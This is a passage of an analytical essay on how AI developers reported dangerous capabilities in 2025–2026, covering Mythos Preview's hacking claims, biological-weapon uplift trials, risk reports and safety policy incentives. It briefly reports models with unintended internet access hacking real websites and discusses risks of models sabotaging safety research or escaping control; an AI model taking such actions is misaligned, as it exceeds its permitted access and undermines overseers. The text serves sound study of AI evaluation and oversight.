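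The warning was also a product launch. In the same announcement, Anthropic reported the highest scores of any model so far on various coding tests, promised up to $100 million of free use, and listed the price that participants would pay afterwards. It also said that it eventually wanted customers to use models of this class at scale, once it had better safeguards. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that by June the company was extending access to about 150 more organisations. Still, withholding the model from the public meant giving up sales in the short run, which Schneier and David Lie counted as "evidence of seriousness" in their essay *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026).

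Anthropic also withheld most of its evidence. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) explained that over 99% of the flaws were still unpatched, so publishing the details would have been irresponsible. They admitted that withholding the details made some of their claims hard to verify. As a partial remedy, they published hashes (short codes computed from the secret documents) and promised to release each document within 135 days of reporting the flaw. Once a document is released, anyone can use its hash to check that Anthropic had it in April and hasn't changed it since.

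The hashes could prove that particular flaws were real, but not how often the model was wrong. Schneier and Lie complained that the public had seen a "highlight reel" without the rate of false alarms in the model's unfiltered output. In *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, Marcus guessed that the model was probably not as dangerous as Anthropic made out, though he praised the company for holding it back. He quoted a friend's view that outsiders can't tell justified panic from advertising, which he and the friend both took as a reason for government oversight.

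### A clear jump in exploiting flaws

Finding a flaw is different from developing an exploit, a working attack that uses the flaw. In a test by Carlini and colleagues, Anthropic's previous best model, Claude Opus 4.6, turned flaws in the Firefox browser into exploits twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview did so 181 times. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) later wrote in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* that the ability to develop exploits had worried Anthropic most and was one of its main reasons for the limited release.

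The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) ran its own tests. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the model succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. It was also the first model to finish a simulated 32-step takeover of a corporate network, which AISI estimated would take a human 20 hours. It finished in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6.

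AISI's simulated networks had no active defenders, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concluded that the model could attack at least small, weakly defended systems after gaining access to the network, but couldn't say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. The test could also have understated the model's ability, because performance was still improving at the limit of 100 million tokens.

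In June, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of them measuring exploit development, into one index. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Anthropic had built one of the four sets of tests that contributed most to the jump and supported the development of two others. AISI's simulations are therefore the most independent evidence, and they support the same conclusion.

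Epoch AI also found that some of the sceptics had been discussing an early version of Mythos Preview, which testers had used for several benchmarks. That version was indeed close to GPT-5.5. The version that Anthropic gave its partners in April was much stronger, and it completed a second AISI simulation that AISI had first reported as unsolved. Both companies' models also scored near the maximum on several older tests, which hid the difference between them.

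### An unclear gain in finding them

A rise in the number of flaws found may reflect more searching rather than a better model. Epoch AI counted the serious flaws recorded by 21 notable organisations and found 142% more than the 2025 baseline in April and 262% more in May. Anthropic had just promised up to $100 million of free use, and organisations were searching much harder. If an old model and a new one each find ten flaws for every $1,000 spent, raising the budget from $100,000 to $362,000 would produce 262% more flaws with either. Epoch AI concluded that the model was very capable at finding flaws, but that earlier models were already very good at it, and that its gain on a fixed budget was unclear.

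The most quoted sceptic was the lead developer of curl, a data transfer program that runs in billions of devices. In daniel.haxx.se's *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026), he wrote that someone with access to Mythos ran it on curl for him, and that its report listed five "confirmed" security flaws. His team accepted one, of low severity. Three were false alarms and the other was an ordinary bug. He called the hype "primarily marketing" and saw no evidence that Mythos found more advanced problems than earlier AI tools. However, those tools had already led to 200 to 300 fixes in curl over the previous eight to ten months, so there was less left to find. He acknowledged that curl was just one piece of software and that Mythos might do much better on others.

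A security company called AISLE tried to reproduce Anthropic's best examples with small, cheap models that anyone can download. Fort reported in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* that these models recovered much of the same analysis. AISLE sells a rival service, so it benefits from its conclusion that the surrounding system matters more than the model. In *Small models also found the vulnerabilities that Mythos found*, a forum discussion, commenters objected that AISLE had given the models the relevant code instead of making them search for it. One commenter counted 18 correct detections out of 18, but also 12 false alarms out of 18. Recognising a flaw in a short extract is much less useful at those rates than it sounds, because a search of 1,000 pieces of code with one real flaw would produce about 667 warnings, 666 of them false.

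Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, went further than the curl developer and said it was "just not true" that Mythos was better at finding flaws than other models. He rightly complained that Anthropic was asking people to trust it, but his own claim also went beyond the published evidence, which lacked the data needed to show that Mythos was no better. Epoch AI thought the model did have a practical advantage, because it raised fewer false alarms and was better at judging which flaws were serious, which saves experts' time.

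### Were there thousands of serious flaws?

Anthropic's April count of thousands was an extrapolation. Contractors had reviewed 198 of the model's reports and agreed exactly with its severity rating in 89% of them. Carlini and colleagues assumed the unreviewed reports would be similar, and they said so in the technical post.

Anthropic gave better evidence in a May update, also called *Project Glasswing* (2026). By then the model had rated 6,202 flaws in open-source software as high or critical. Reviewers, mostly from independent firms, had checked 1,752 of these and found that 90.6% were real, but only 62.4% were both real and of high or critical severity. Readers of the April post would have expected more of the ratings to be confirmed, though the two samples may not be comparable. If the 62.4% rate held for all 6,202, nearly 3,900 would be serious, so "thousands" was probably right even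 though the first evidence for it was too flattering.

Schneier also found it strange that almost none of the flaws had been fixed. Software maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 serious ones Anthropic had reported. Anthropic had already said in the same update that most of the usual 90-day period remained, that it was probably missing some unannounced patches, and that volunteers were overloaded. These explanations are plausible, and a low number of patches is weak evidence about whether the flaws are real. Anthropic also conceded that many publicly available models could already find large numbers of flaws, though not the most sophisticated ones.

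### How a sincere warning can mislead

The evidence supported the April announcement's claims about exploits and probably its claims about the number of flaws. The announcement also claimed a "leap" in both finding and exploiting flaws, but outsiders could not confirm the leap in finding them. The record can be explained without assuming bad faith. Anthropic had a good reason to keep the details secret, but this left readers to judge the full set of findings by its most impressive examples.

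Listeners then added their own inferences. Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for the non-profit 80,000 Hours, told his audience in April that the model was "an AI that can break into almost any computer on Earth". He had reasoned that it could find serious flaws in every major system, that the best government hackers could do about the same, and that those hackers can get into almost any ordinary device if they try. He later withdrew the line in *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*, noting that iPhones resist all but the best government hackers, and that a model may find serious flaws in a system without being able to combine enough of them to break in. He still thought AI had become a huge problem for cybersecurity.

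In *On Anthropic's Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing*, Schneier (2026) called the launch "very much a PR play" but said in the same post that the people panicking were correct about the problem. A warning can be good publicity and broadly true, yet still be wrong about the size of the danger. Repeated warnings of this kind may also wear down readers' trust.

When a company exaggerates in an ordinary advertisement, its competitors have a reason to object. AISLE did object, because it sells a tool for finding flaws without Mythos. But OpenAI, Anthropic's closest competitor, sells the same kind of models, and it responded by announcing that its own new model was also too dangerous for general release. Schneier presumed that OpenAI wanted some of the attention. OpenAI may have been right about its model, but either way it had little to gain by arguing that such models were less dangerous than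 Anthropic claimed.

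## Which way published reports have leaned

Between May and August 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each released a model with a warning that it might give dangerous help with biological weapons. None had shown that its model had crossed the threshold in its own safety policy, but all three added safeguards. These are the clearest examples of developers favoring the more dangerous interpretation of uncertain results. The same companies have also published reassurances with little support, and in August 2026 Anthropic described the speed of its research more reassuringly to the public than in a private version of the same report.

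### Three warnings in 2025

Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, in a trial that gave people two days to write a full plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group could use the internet but not Anthropic's models, and another had Opus 4 with its safeguards removed. Graders from Deloitte, a consulting firm, marked the plans. Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) gives average scores of 25% for the internet group and 63% for the Opus 4 group, a ratio of 2.53. Anthropic's threshold for concern was 2.8 times the internet group's score, or about 70%. Everyone in the Opus 4 group also made critical mistakes.

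Opus 4 scored 63%, below the 70% threshold, but with a margin of 13 points either way, its range included 70%. The smaller Claude Sonnet 4 scored 42% with a margin of 11 points, so even the top of its range was well below the threshold. Anthropic gave Opus 4 its stronger safeguards (ASL-3) and left Sonnet 4 with the ordinary ones. The precautionary rule in the Larch example would have sorted the two models the same way.

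In addition to the trial, Deloitte staff with biosecurity experience questioned Opus 4 over three days. They found substantially more risk at some steps toward a weapon, but also errors that would stop many attackers. Anthropic wrote that it was "no longer comfortable ruling out the need for ASL-3 safeguards". That wording describes the evidence accurately, since it expresses doubt about safety without concluding that the model was dangerous. The safeguards included classifiers that block dangerous exchanges as they happen, rewards for outsiders who find ways around them, vetting of users who want exemptions, and tighter protection against theft of the model.

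In its July 2025 system card for ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can browse the web and carry out tasks, OpenAI wrote that it would treat the model as having "High" capability in biology as a precaution. The threshold for High was meaningful help to a novice in causing severe harm, and OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that the model could give such help. It trained the model to refuse more dangerous requests, monitored conversations for biological threats, and prepared to act against the accounts of people who misused it.

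Google DeepMind made the most limited claim of the three. In August it reported that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, a model that spends longer reasoning before it answers, had enough knowledge in some scenarios to reach the early warning level for help with weapons of mass destruction. That level is deliberately set below the threshold, so the result meant that the model might be close to the threshold. The company too added safeguards as a precaution.

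All three developers separated the evidence from the precaution in their full reports, much as supporters of neutral reporting would want. But their labels leaned toward caution, since "High" sounds like a test result when a journalist leaves out that the label was precautionary.

### What happened to the label afterwards

Anthropic never settled whether Opus 4 was over the threshold. In a February 2026 report, it still had "significant uncertainty" about the risk from Opus 4 and its successors. Since launching Opus 4, it had required the stronger safeguards for every model of similar or greater general ability and saved the expensive uplift trial for weaker models that might not need those safeguards. The report therefore lists Opus 4's trial result in the column for Claude Opus 4.6, a much newer model that never went through the trial.

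This is a sensible way to spend a testing budget, because Opus 4.6 was going to get the safeguards whatever the trial's result. But the result would have helped readers judge how fast the danger was growing, since the same label covers a model that raises scores 2.5-fold and one that raises them by much more.

Another choice in the same table makes the models look more dangerous. On one virology task, Anthropic reported Sonnet 4.5's score of 0.89 instead of Opus 4.6's because Sonnet's was higher. It did the same for some of the weaker models. Anthropic marked each substitution, so readers can correct for the changes, but neither column describes a single model.

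Anthropic handled a different threshold more neatly that month, taking the precaution without declaring that Opus 4.6 had crossed it. The model was good enough at AI research that the company found it hard to rule out the next level of concern. Anthropic had already promised to write a sabotage risk report that met the standard for that level for every model stronger than Opus 4.5, "so as not to rely on difficult and subjective assessments of model capabilities".

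Later classifications leaned in both directions. Anthropic wrote in September 2026 that Mythos 5.1 "may cross" its threshold for known weapons. In November it declared in a securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated research because of what it expected from future models. But *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) notes that Anthropic's newest system card, dated the day before the filing, put the current model under that threshold. According to FutureSearch, Google DeepMind's card for Gemini 4 Argon lists the company's thresholds for automating and accelerating AI research as not reached.

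### Novices in the laboratory

Trials with novices partly test the 2025 warnings. Active Site, a research organisation, ran the most relevant trial between June and August 2025. It randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet and AI models. The participants attempted physical laboratory tasks that together resemble producing a virus from genetic material.

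Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The group with AI did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of the differences was statistically significant. In cell culture, for example, 69% of those with AI succeeded, compared with 55% of those without it. When the researchers pooled the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical one about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

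The trial is too small to support a headline such as "AI doesn't help novices". With four successes in one group and five in the other, a standard calculation gives a 95% interval for the ratio of success rates from about 0.2 to 2.8. The trial does count against a very large effect, because far more than four people would have finished if the models had turned most novices into competent virologists.

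Researchers at Scale AI, which supplies data and tests to AI developers, and the non-profit SecureBio got a much more alarming result from tasks done on a computer. Novices with access to AI models were about four times as accurate as novices with only the internet, and they beat experts on three of the four tests for which the researchers had expert scores. The two results are compatible if AI helps much more with knowledge than with hands-on skill. Anthropic's own trial measured written plans, which makes it more like the computer study than the laboratory one, so it could have overstated how much Opus 4 would help someone working in a laboratory.

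Neither study shows whether Opus 4, ChatGPT agent or Deep Think was over its developer's threshold, because both measured the effect of having AI models available, and no developer had defined its threshold as a result in a trial like these. The laboratory result is still the best evidence that the warnings of mid-2025 would have been false alarms if the developers had worded them as findings. But the developers wrote only that they couldn't rule the danger out, and the laboratory result doesn't contradict that, since its interval reaches 2.8. A trial from the summer of 2025 offers little reassurance about the stronger models of 2026.

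### Safe for reasons not given

Developers were less careful with claims that a model was safe. In *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, Stein-Perlman (2025) reviewed published results from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic and found that the companies usually did not explain why the scores, many of them high, meant that a model lacked dangerous abilities.

OpenAI's o3 model matched or clearly beat the human experts on three of the four biology tests that OpenAI reported, and the company said that scores on the fourth were nearly as high as they could go. OpenAI described its models as "on the cusp of being able to meaningfully help novices" but still placed o3 under the threshold, without explaining how it decided this. A few months later, it treated ChatGPT agent as above the threshold.

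Google DeepMind judged that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked dangerous abilities in this field based on six multiple-choice tests and some open-ended probing. It didn't share the results of the probing or give human scores for comparison. In cybersecurity, OpenAI reported that its Deep Research system solved 70% of a set of professional-level hacking puzzles. It concluded that the system did not perform well enough to be dangerous, but gave readers no way to tell whether 80% would have been enough.

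Even the Claude 4 system card, the source of the Opus 4 warning, has this problem in its treatment of Sonnet 4. Stein-Perlman complained that Anthropic kept pointing out that Sonnet 4 was weaker than Opus 4, which doesn't show that it was weak enough. He also called the threshold in the uplift trial absurd. The threshold was 2.8 times the control group's score, so it rises with that score. If the control group, which had only the internet, had scored 40%, people using the model would have needed to score 112% to reach it.

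Readers were also not told that some tests had lost their value. Anthropic had written in its report on an earlier model that one set of biology questions was saturated and no longer valid for ruling out danger. The Claude 4 card used the questions again without mentioning this, and reported that the models were below the threshold.

Poor elicitation further weakened the reassurances. On part of a benchmark of AI research tasks, Anthropic scored its Claude Sonnet 3.7 at 0.24 and the older Sonnet 3.6 at 0.21, but METR had scored the older model at 0.51. Anthropic cautioned that its scores weren't directly comparable with METR's but didn't explain the difference. Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on its only test of this kind, then recalculated it to allow the model several attempts and got about 0.72. Allowing several attempts is fairer when the user can tell which one worked,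 as researchers writing code often can.

In these examples, developers accepted less evidence for safety than for danger, which is the reverse of conservatism. The models may still have been safe, since a developer with good unpublished reasons for thinking so would produce the same thin report as one with none. Stein-Perlman therefore mainly asked companies to explain how they interpret their results and what would change their minds, which he thought should be easy.

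### Sixteen colleagues

In February 2026, Anthropic published a risk report that included more of its reasoning, which reviewers could then check. One section covered the danger that AI might automate research and development, especially AI research, and speed up progress faster than anyone could manage. Anthropic rated the risk of a catastrophe from this as very low because it believed Opus 4.6 was far from being able to do all the work.

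Anthropic's tests could no longer rule out that Opus 4.6 was equal to an entry-level researcher. The model scored at or near the top on most tasks in one internal set. On another, Anthropic had decided that a score under 0.6 would rule out a model at that level, and Opus 4.6 scored 0.613. The company therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 members of its technical staff. It asked them whether the model, given better tools, could probably replace an entry-level researcher within three months, and reported that none of them thought so.

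METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) describes what that sentence left out. Five of the 16 had at first given a more worrying answer. Anthropic went back to those five and concluded that they had been thinking of a different or easier threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. One of them never directly answered the question, and Anthropic counted that as a no. METR listed this as a significant problem with the original report, but dropped the complaint in the updated review because it expected Anthropic to correct the text.

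Anthropic checked only the answers that implied danger, which is the opposite of the accountants' rule of verifying good news more than bad. Suppose that 20 of 100 employees think a model can replace a junior researcher and 80 don't, but one in ten of each group misreads the question and gives the wrong answer. Then 26 people will answer that it can. If the company rechecks only those 26, it will correct eight mistakes and end up with 18, missing the two people who wrongly answered no. The recheck was worth doing because it brought the count closer to the true 20, but all the remaining error is in the reassuring direction. METR saw no sign that Anthropic had put strong pressure on the five, though it received only summaries of the conversations.

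The answer options were a bigger problem, because the lowest probability anyone could choose was "less than 50%". Anthropic would have reported the same unanimous result whether all 16 respondents thought the chance was 45% or zero. METR suggested adding an option below 1%, or letting people write in any figure.

The wording may also have influenced people's answers. The survey's title mentioned the threshold the company was trying to rule in or out, and the table with the key question referred to abilities "that we don't expect to see" in the next three months. METR also doubted that people can judge how much AI helps them, because it had found in earlier experiments that they often can't. Staff in this survey estimated their own productivity gains at anywhere from 30% to 700%.

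METR also saw a gap in Anthropic's reasoning that better survey questions wouldn't fix. Anthropic had argued that the risk was very low because the model couldn't fully automate research. But this didn't rule out the dangerous possibility that progress might still speed up enormously if AI did all the coding, experiments and analysis while humans only chose the direction.

Despite all this, METR agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low. It wrote that it would probably have disagreed if it had had only the evidence in the original report. It agreed because of its own tests of the model and because people had used Opus 4.6 for months without any credible report of it automating a field of research. That record of use didn't exist when Anthropic published the report.

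Anthropic treated two results close to a threshold in opposite ways. Opus 4 scored slightly below the threshold in biology, and Anthropic acted as though it had scored above. Opus 4.6 scored slightly above the rule-out threshold in research, and Anthropic concluded from a survey that the capability could still be ruled out. Scoring above a rule-out threshold doesn't show that a model is dangerous, so Anthropic did nothing improper by looking for other evidence. But a conservative reporter would have wanted stronger evidence than the survey before writing "very low", and a neutral one would at least have reported the five doubtful answers alongside the result.

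### "Low" when the argument led to "very low"

Six months later, Anthropic rated another risk higher than its own argument implied. Its August 2026 *Risk Report* assesses the chance that its models will deliberately cause catastrophic harm, for instance by sabotaging safety research or escaping the company's control. The argument has eight main claims, including that the models are unlikely to be very good at acting covertly, that severe misalignment across many situations would probably have been noticed, and that the company would probably limit the damage from the kinds of misalignment it knows about.

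According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*, Anthropic thought these arguments probably still supported its earlier rating of "very low", but chose "low" out of caution because it had become less certain. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that the company cited recent cybersecurity incidents. In one review of old tests, Anthropic found 141,006 runs in which a model had unintended internet access, including three incidents in which models hacked real websites. Anthropic had not noticed any of this until trouble at OpenAI prompted it to look.

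This appears to be the most open kind of conservative reporting, because it states the lean, its size and the reason for it. A reader who wants the company's central view can move the rating back by one step. But Mowshowitz pointed out that the rating may not be cautious at all. Anthropic's eighth claim is that the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment is "low". If that risk belongs in the total, the total can't be "very low", however small the other risks are.

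Suppose "low" means a chance of catastrophe above 1 in 2,000. If deliberate tampering carries a risk of 1 in 1,000 and accidental misalignment a risk of 1 in 10,000, the total is 1.1 in 1,000, which is "low" rather than "very low". Anthropic used the eighth claim to justify leaving tampering out of the rest of its analysis, so it may have meant the rating to cover only accidents. If the rating also covered tampering, "low" was the best estimate on these numbers. Mowshowitz was inclined to say "medium", and found several of the supporting arguments weaker than he had expected.

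Nobody can settle this from the report, because the ratings have no numbers. They are also hard to follow over time. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) recorded the rating for automated research as staying at "low", although February's summary table had it at "very low". The mistake is understandable, since Anthropic had used both phrases for that risk in February, a few pages apart. Between February and August, Anthropic rated the risk from Mythos Preview "very low, but higher than for previous models", so the risk could rise without a change in the rating.

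The August report also contained a correction that supports some caution. Anthropic had described its classifiers as a main protection against biological misuse since the launch of Opus 4. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* explains that they did not run on contractors' traffic from May 2025 until April 2026. As Mowshowitz noted, Anthropic retroactively raised February's rating for known weapons from "very low" to "low". The February rating had been too reassuring because the company was wrong about its own safeguards, and more careful wording about the model would not have fixed that. If a developer regularly discovers problems like this, raising its other ratings may just make them accurate, though one discovery isn't enough to show how far to raise them.

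Outside reviewers had less information on misalignment than on research speed. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) described their work for METR as relatively lightweight and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but it made no redactions, and METR changed none of its conclusions.

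### Just under two

The August report leaned the other way on research speed. Anthropic's threshold was the point at which automating research had doubled the pace of AI progress from what it was before AI began to help. The company acknowledged in the public report that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2".

Anthropic's private report was less definite than its public one, according to METR's reading of both, as recounted in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Anthropic's central estimate of the speed-up was just below 2, and the company thought that figure more likely to be too high than too low. But it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". Using numbers in the private report, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative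 than "less than two".

The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in any such measurement. If the estimate had a standard error of 0.2, for example, and no bias in either direction, there would be a 44% chance that the true figure was over 2. Anthropic thought the estimate was probably too high, which lowers that chance. But if the company put the odds at two to one that the true figure was below 1.97, the chance of it being over 2 would still be nearly a third. The public sentence was true as a best estimate, but "not yet" suggests there was no chance that the figure was over 2.

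Anthropic did give the public some warning. SiliconANGLE quoted it as being "less confident in this assessment" than before. But a reader could take that as a slight loss of confidence in a comfortable margin, and only readers of the private version could tell that there was hardly any margin. Competitors might have learned something from the underlying data, but very little from the word "roughly".

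The report also replaced February's survey with a new test, which measured how often a model could find the root cause of problems that Anthropic's researchers had once solved. Mowshowitz gives the scores as 54.8% for Mythos Preview, 50.3% for Mythos 5 and 62.8% for an unreleased model called Model 2. Anthropic thought that a model able to replace its research staff would score about 85%. Stating that figure answers one of Stein-Perlman's complaints. But the company had removed the problems that Mythos Preview solved reliably, so 62.8% is a score on the harder ones. If Mythos Preview reliably solved 40 of every 100 original problems and Model 2 can solve those too, Model 2 would solve about 78 of the 100. This isn't a problem if Anthropic chose 85% with the harder set in mind, but readers who take 62.8% as the share of all such problems will underrate the model.

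In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026), METR agreed that the models as of July 15, the date the report covered, posed a low risk of catastrophe. But it thought they had plausibly already crossed the early warning threshold. These judgements are consistent because the threshold comes long before the catastrophe. Anthropic's worst case was a runaway process that achieves the equivalent of at least a thousandfold increase in computing resources within a year, and it regarded a doubling of the pace as a possible early sign.

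Leaning toward a finding of danger is easiest to justify for an early warning, because a warning that comes a few months too soon leads the developer to finish its preparations early. Waiting until the best estimate is clearly past the threshold defeats much of the warning's purpose, especially when the capability being measured is improving at an accelerating rate.

A second document, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), assessed how fast the company was progressing by the autumn. Brinsa reports that most of the team thought Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though they wouldn't have been surprised by 1.3 or three times. Their main calculation from benchmark scores gave 1.9, with an interval from 1.5 to 2.8, and other reasonable assumptions gave estimates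 from 1.1 to 2.9. In polls, staff said that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work, which shows again that such impressions are a poor guide to the pace of progress.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that Ajeya Cotra of METR read the findings and Anthropic's policy and thought that the threshold "has already been crossed". The numbers are less conclusive. METR put AI's share of the increase at roughly 80%. If the pace doubled and AI supplied 80% of the increase, then AI alone raised the pace to 1.8 times its earlier level, which is still below the threshold on a strict reading. So even in October, the best-supported public statement would have been that Anthropic was close to the threshold and might well be over it. Anthropic had conceded the same about July in its private report.

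According to METR, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so readers can't check METR's conclusion. Anthropic's reason was that the details could speed up other developers. Without METR's access, though, nobody outside Anthropic would have known that the public and private versions differed in tone.

The developers were most cautious in biology, where they had filters ready to switch on. Mowshowitz judged that Anthropic was not close to completing the safeguards it had planned for its automated-research threshold. The table lists the main cases.

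| Disclosure | Evidence | Wording | Lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3, 2025 | Matched or beat experts on three of four biology tests | "On the cusp", but under the threshold | Reassuring, with no explanation |
| Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | Plans scored 2.53 times the control group's, against a line of 2.8 | Could not rule out the need for stronger safeguards | Label toward danger, text neutral |
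| Claude Sonnet 4, May 2025 | 1.70 times the control group's score | Below the thresholds of concern | Mildly reassuring, as Anthropic barely explained the thresholds |
| ChatGPT agent, July 2025 | No definitive evidence of meaningful help to novices | Treated as High as a precaution | Label toward danger, text neutral |
| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, August 2025 | Enough technical knowledge in some scenarios | Early warning level reached | Slightly toward danger |
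| Anthropic on automated research, February 2026 | 0.613 against a rule-out line of 0.6, and a survey of 16 staff | "Very low" risk | Reassuring, though METR agreed with the conclusion |
| Anthropic on known weapons, February 2026 | Relied on filters that did not cover contractors | "Very low but not negligible", later changed to "low" | Reassuring by mistake |
| Anthropic on misalignment, August 2026 | Arguments for "very low", but recent security incidents | "Low" | One step toward danger, or none if tampering counts |
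| Anthropic on research speed, August 2026 | Central estimate just under 2, with more than 2 plausible | "Not yet by a factor of 2" | Reassuring |

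## How safety policies and laws push developers to understate or overstate danger

A developer that declares a model over a capability threshold usually has to take costly measures, which gives it a reason to decide that the model is under. Suppose Larch's developer privately thinks Larch has probably crossed a threshold. If it says nothing, it estimates a 50% chance that outsiders will find out and it will lose $300 million of business, so silence costs $150 million on average. The developer does better to declare the crossing if that only requires $20 million of filters, but to keep quiet if it requires a pause that costs $1 billion.

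A developer can understate danger without lying, because ambiguous tests offer plenty of respectable reasons to doubt an alarming result. Under an early version of Anthropic's policy, if a test suggested danger before the safeguards were ready, the company was to pause training and then examine whether the test had been overly conservative. That check is sensible, but a company that never examines whether its reassuring tests were too lax will err toward reassurance. The biology warnings of 2025 fit the same incentive, since the developers already had filters for that field.

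Borrowers near a loan covenant have the same problem. A furniture maker whose loan requires net assets of $80 million might have $81 million on paper, including $2 million of stock that it ought to write off. Writing it off would breach the covenant, so the firm has a reason to believe the stock will still sell. In 2002, Ilia Dichev and Douglas Skinner looked for such behaviour in a large sample of US loans and found unusually few borrowers just below their covenant limits and unusually many at or just above them. They also found that lenders set covenants tightly, as tripwires, and that borrowers often breached them without being in serious trouble. A borrower that expects its bank to waive a minor breach has less reason to fudge the value of its stock.

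### Lowering the price of a declaration

Anthropic used a similar argument when it replaced its *Responsible Scaling Policy* with version 3 in February 2026. Earlier versions allowed the company to deploy a model over a threshold only after it had put the stronger safeguards in place and tested again. According to Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company had also committed to pausing if it couldn't get the safeguards ready in time.

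Anthropic's main argument for the change was that if it stopped while less careful developers carried on, the world might end up less safe. It also argued that the old policy gave it an incentive not to declare that thresholds had been crossed, which could mislead the public about the risk.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3, thought that Anthropic might well reach the next thresholds within two years. The old policy would then have required security strong enough to keep out state-backed hackers, which he thought impossible by then without a pause or near-pause. Declaring a threshold crossed would have hurt the company badly, and he expected little public benefit because the evidence would probably be too ambiguous to persuade anyone else to slow down. He felt enormous pressure to find that the models lacked the relevant abilities, though he didn't think the company had made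 unreasonable calls. His account is good evidence that the pressure existed, but someone inside the company is poorly placed to judge whether it affected the results.

Version 3 separates Anthropic's plans from its recommendations for the industry. Under the July 2026 version, crossing the threshold for automated research commits the company to ambitious security research, logs of all critical development work, systematic checks of its models' behaviour, and better internal attempts to break its safeguards. Security against the strongest attackers is now only among the industry recommendations, which Anthropic says it can't commit to following unilaterally. Declaring the threshold crossed still requires the company to submit its risk reports to outside review, but it no longer implies a pause.

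Critics replied that a commitment a company can drop when it becomes hard to keep was never worth much. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Mowshowitz, 2026) welcomed the honesty but concluded that there are now "no commitments, only statements of intent". Many people had accepted rapid AI development because they thought a failed safety test would stop it. Mowshowitz worried that Anthropic would invest too little in precautions if it no longer faced having to stop. He also quoted Oliver Habryka, who thought the old policy was unworkable and agreed with abandoning it. Habryka still wanted the company held to account for the promise, which its employees had described to him as binding.

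Williams and Freund argued that a pause would have been a credible signal that Anthropic took the risk seriously, because it would have cost so much. A report that calls the risk unacceptable won't have the same effect if the company goes on selling the model. They were still more positive than negative about the change, partly because they had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause.

Karnofsky is probably right that a declaration is more likely to be honest when it has fewer consequences for the developer, and Williams and Freund are right that such a declaration is also less persuasive. Anthropic provided a weak test in November 2026, when it declared that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated research, which was similar to the one that had worried Karnofsky under the old policy. It might have been slower to do so if the declaration had implied a pause. But its models had also improved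 a lot by then, METR had just published an outside assessment, and the company was about to sell shares.

Loan covenants work partly because an auditor checks the borrower's figures. Anthropic likewise says in its policy that third parties should ideally decide whether a developer's safety arguments are adequate. If an outsider decided whether Larch was over the threshold, the developer would have less control over the answer, and the consequences of crossing it could stay severe. For now, as Williams and Freund complained, Anthropic mostly sets its own goals and judges its own progress.

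### California's ban on misleading statements

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, forbids developers of the largest models from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from those models or how they manage it. The ban exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable under the circumstances. Its wording is not limited to statements that make a model look safer, so it also covers those that exaggerate the danger.

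Larch's developer thinks there is a 20% chance that Larch is over the threshold for known weapons. If the system card reads "Larch can help novices make biological weapons" without mentioning the 20%, it could easily mislead a regulator or a customer about something important. The developer might argue that it acted in good faith because it exaggerated to protect the public. It would still have to show that the statement was reasonable, which would be difficult if it had recorded the 20% estimate in its own files and could have disclosed it by adding one sentence to the card.

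The case is easier for a developer that has published a rule for classifying models as a precaution. If the card says a model is "over" the threshold and refers to that rule, it accurately reports how the developer classified the model. The card is safer still if it says that the classification is a precaution, as OpenAI's did for ChatGPT agent. Reporting a worst case could therefore breach SB 53 if the card doesn't identify it as one, but almost certainly wouldn't if it does.

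Still, prosecution for exaggerating danger seems unlikely. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the law, so a customer who bought unnecessary filters can't sue under it, and an attorney general will be keener to pursue a company that hid a danger. The fine is also at most $1 million per violation, and it applies only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, so it would be less than 0.2% of their sales. A fine of that size would hardly affect a developer's decision if a pause would cost $1 billion.

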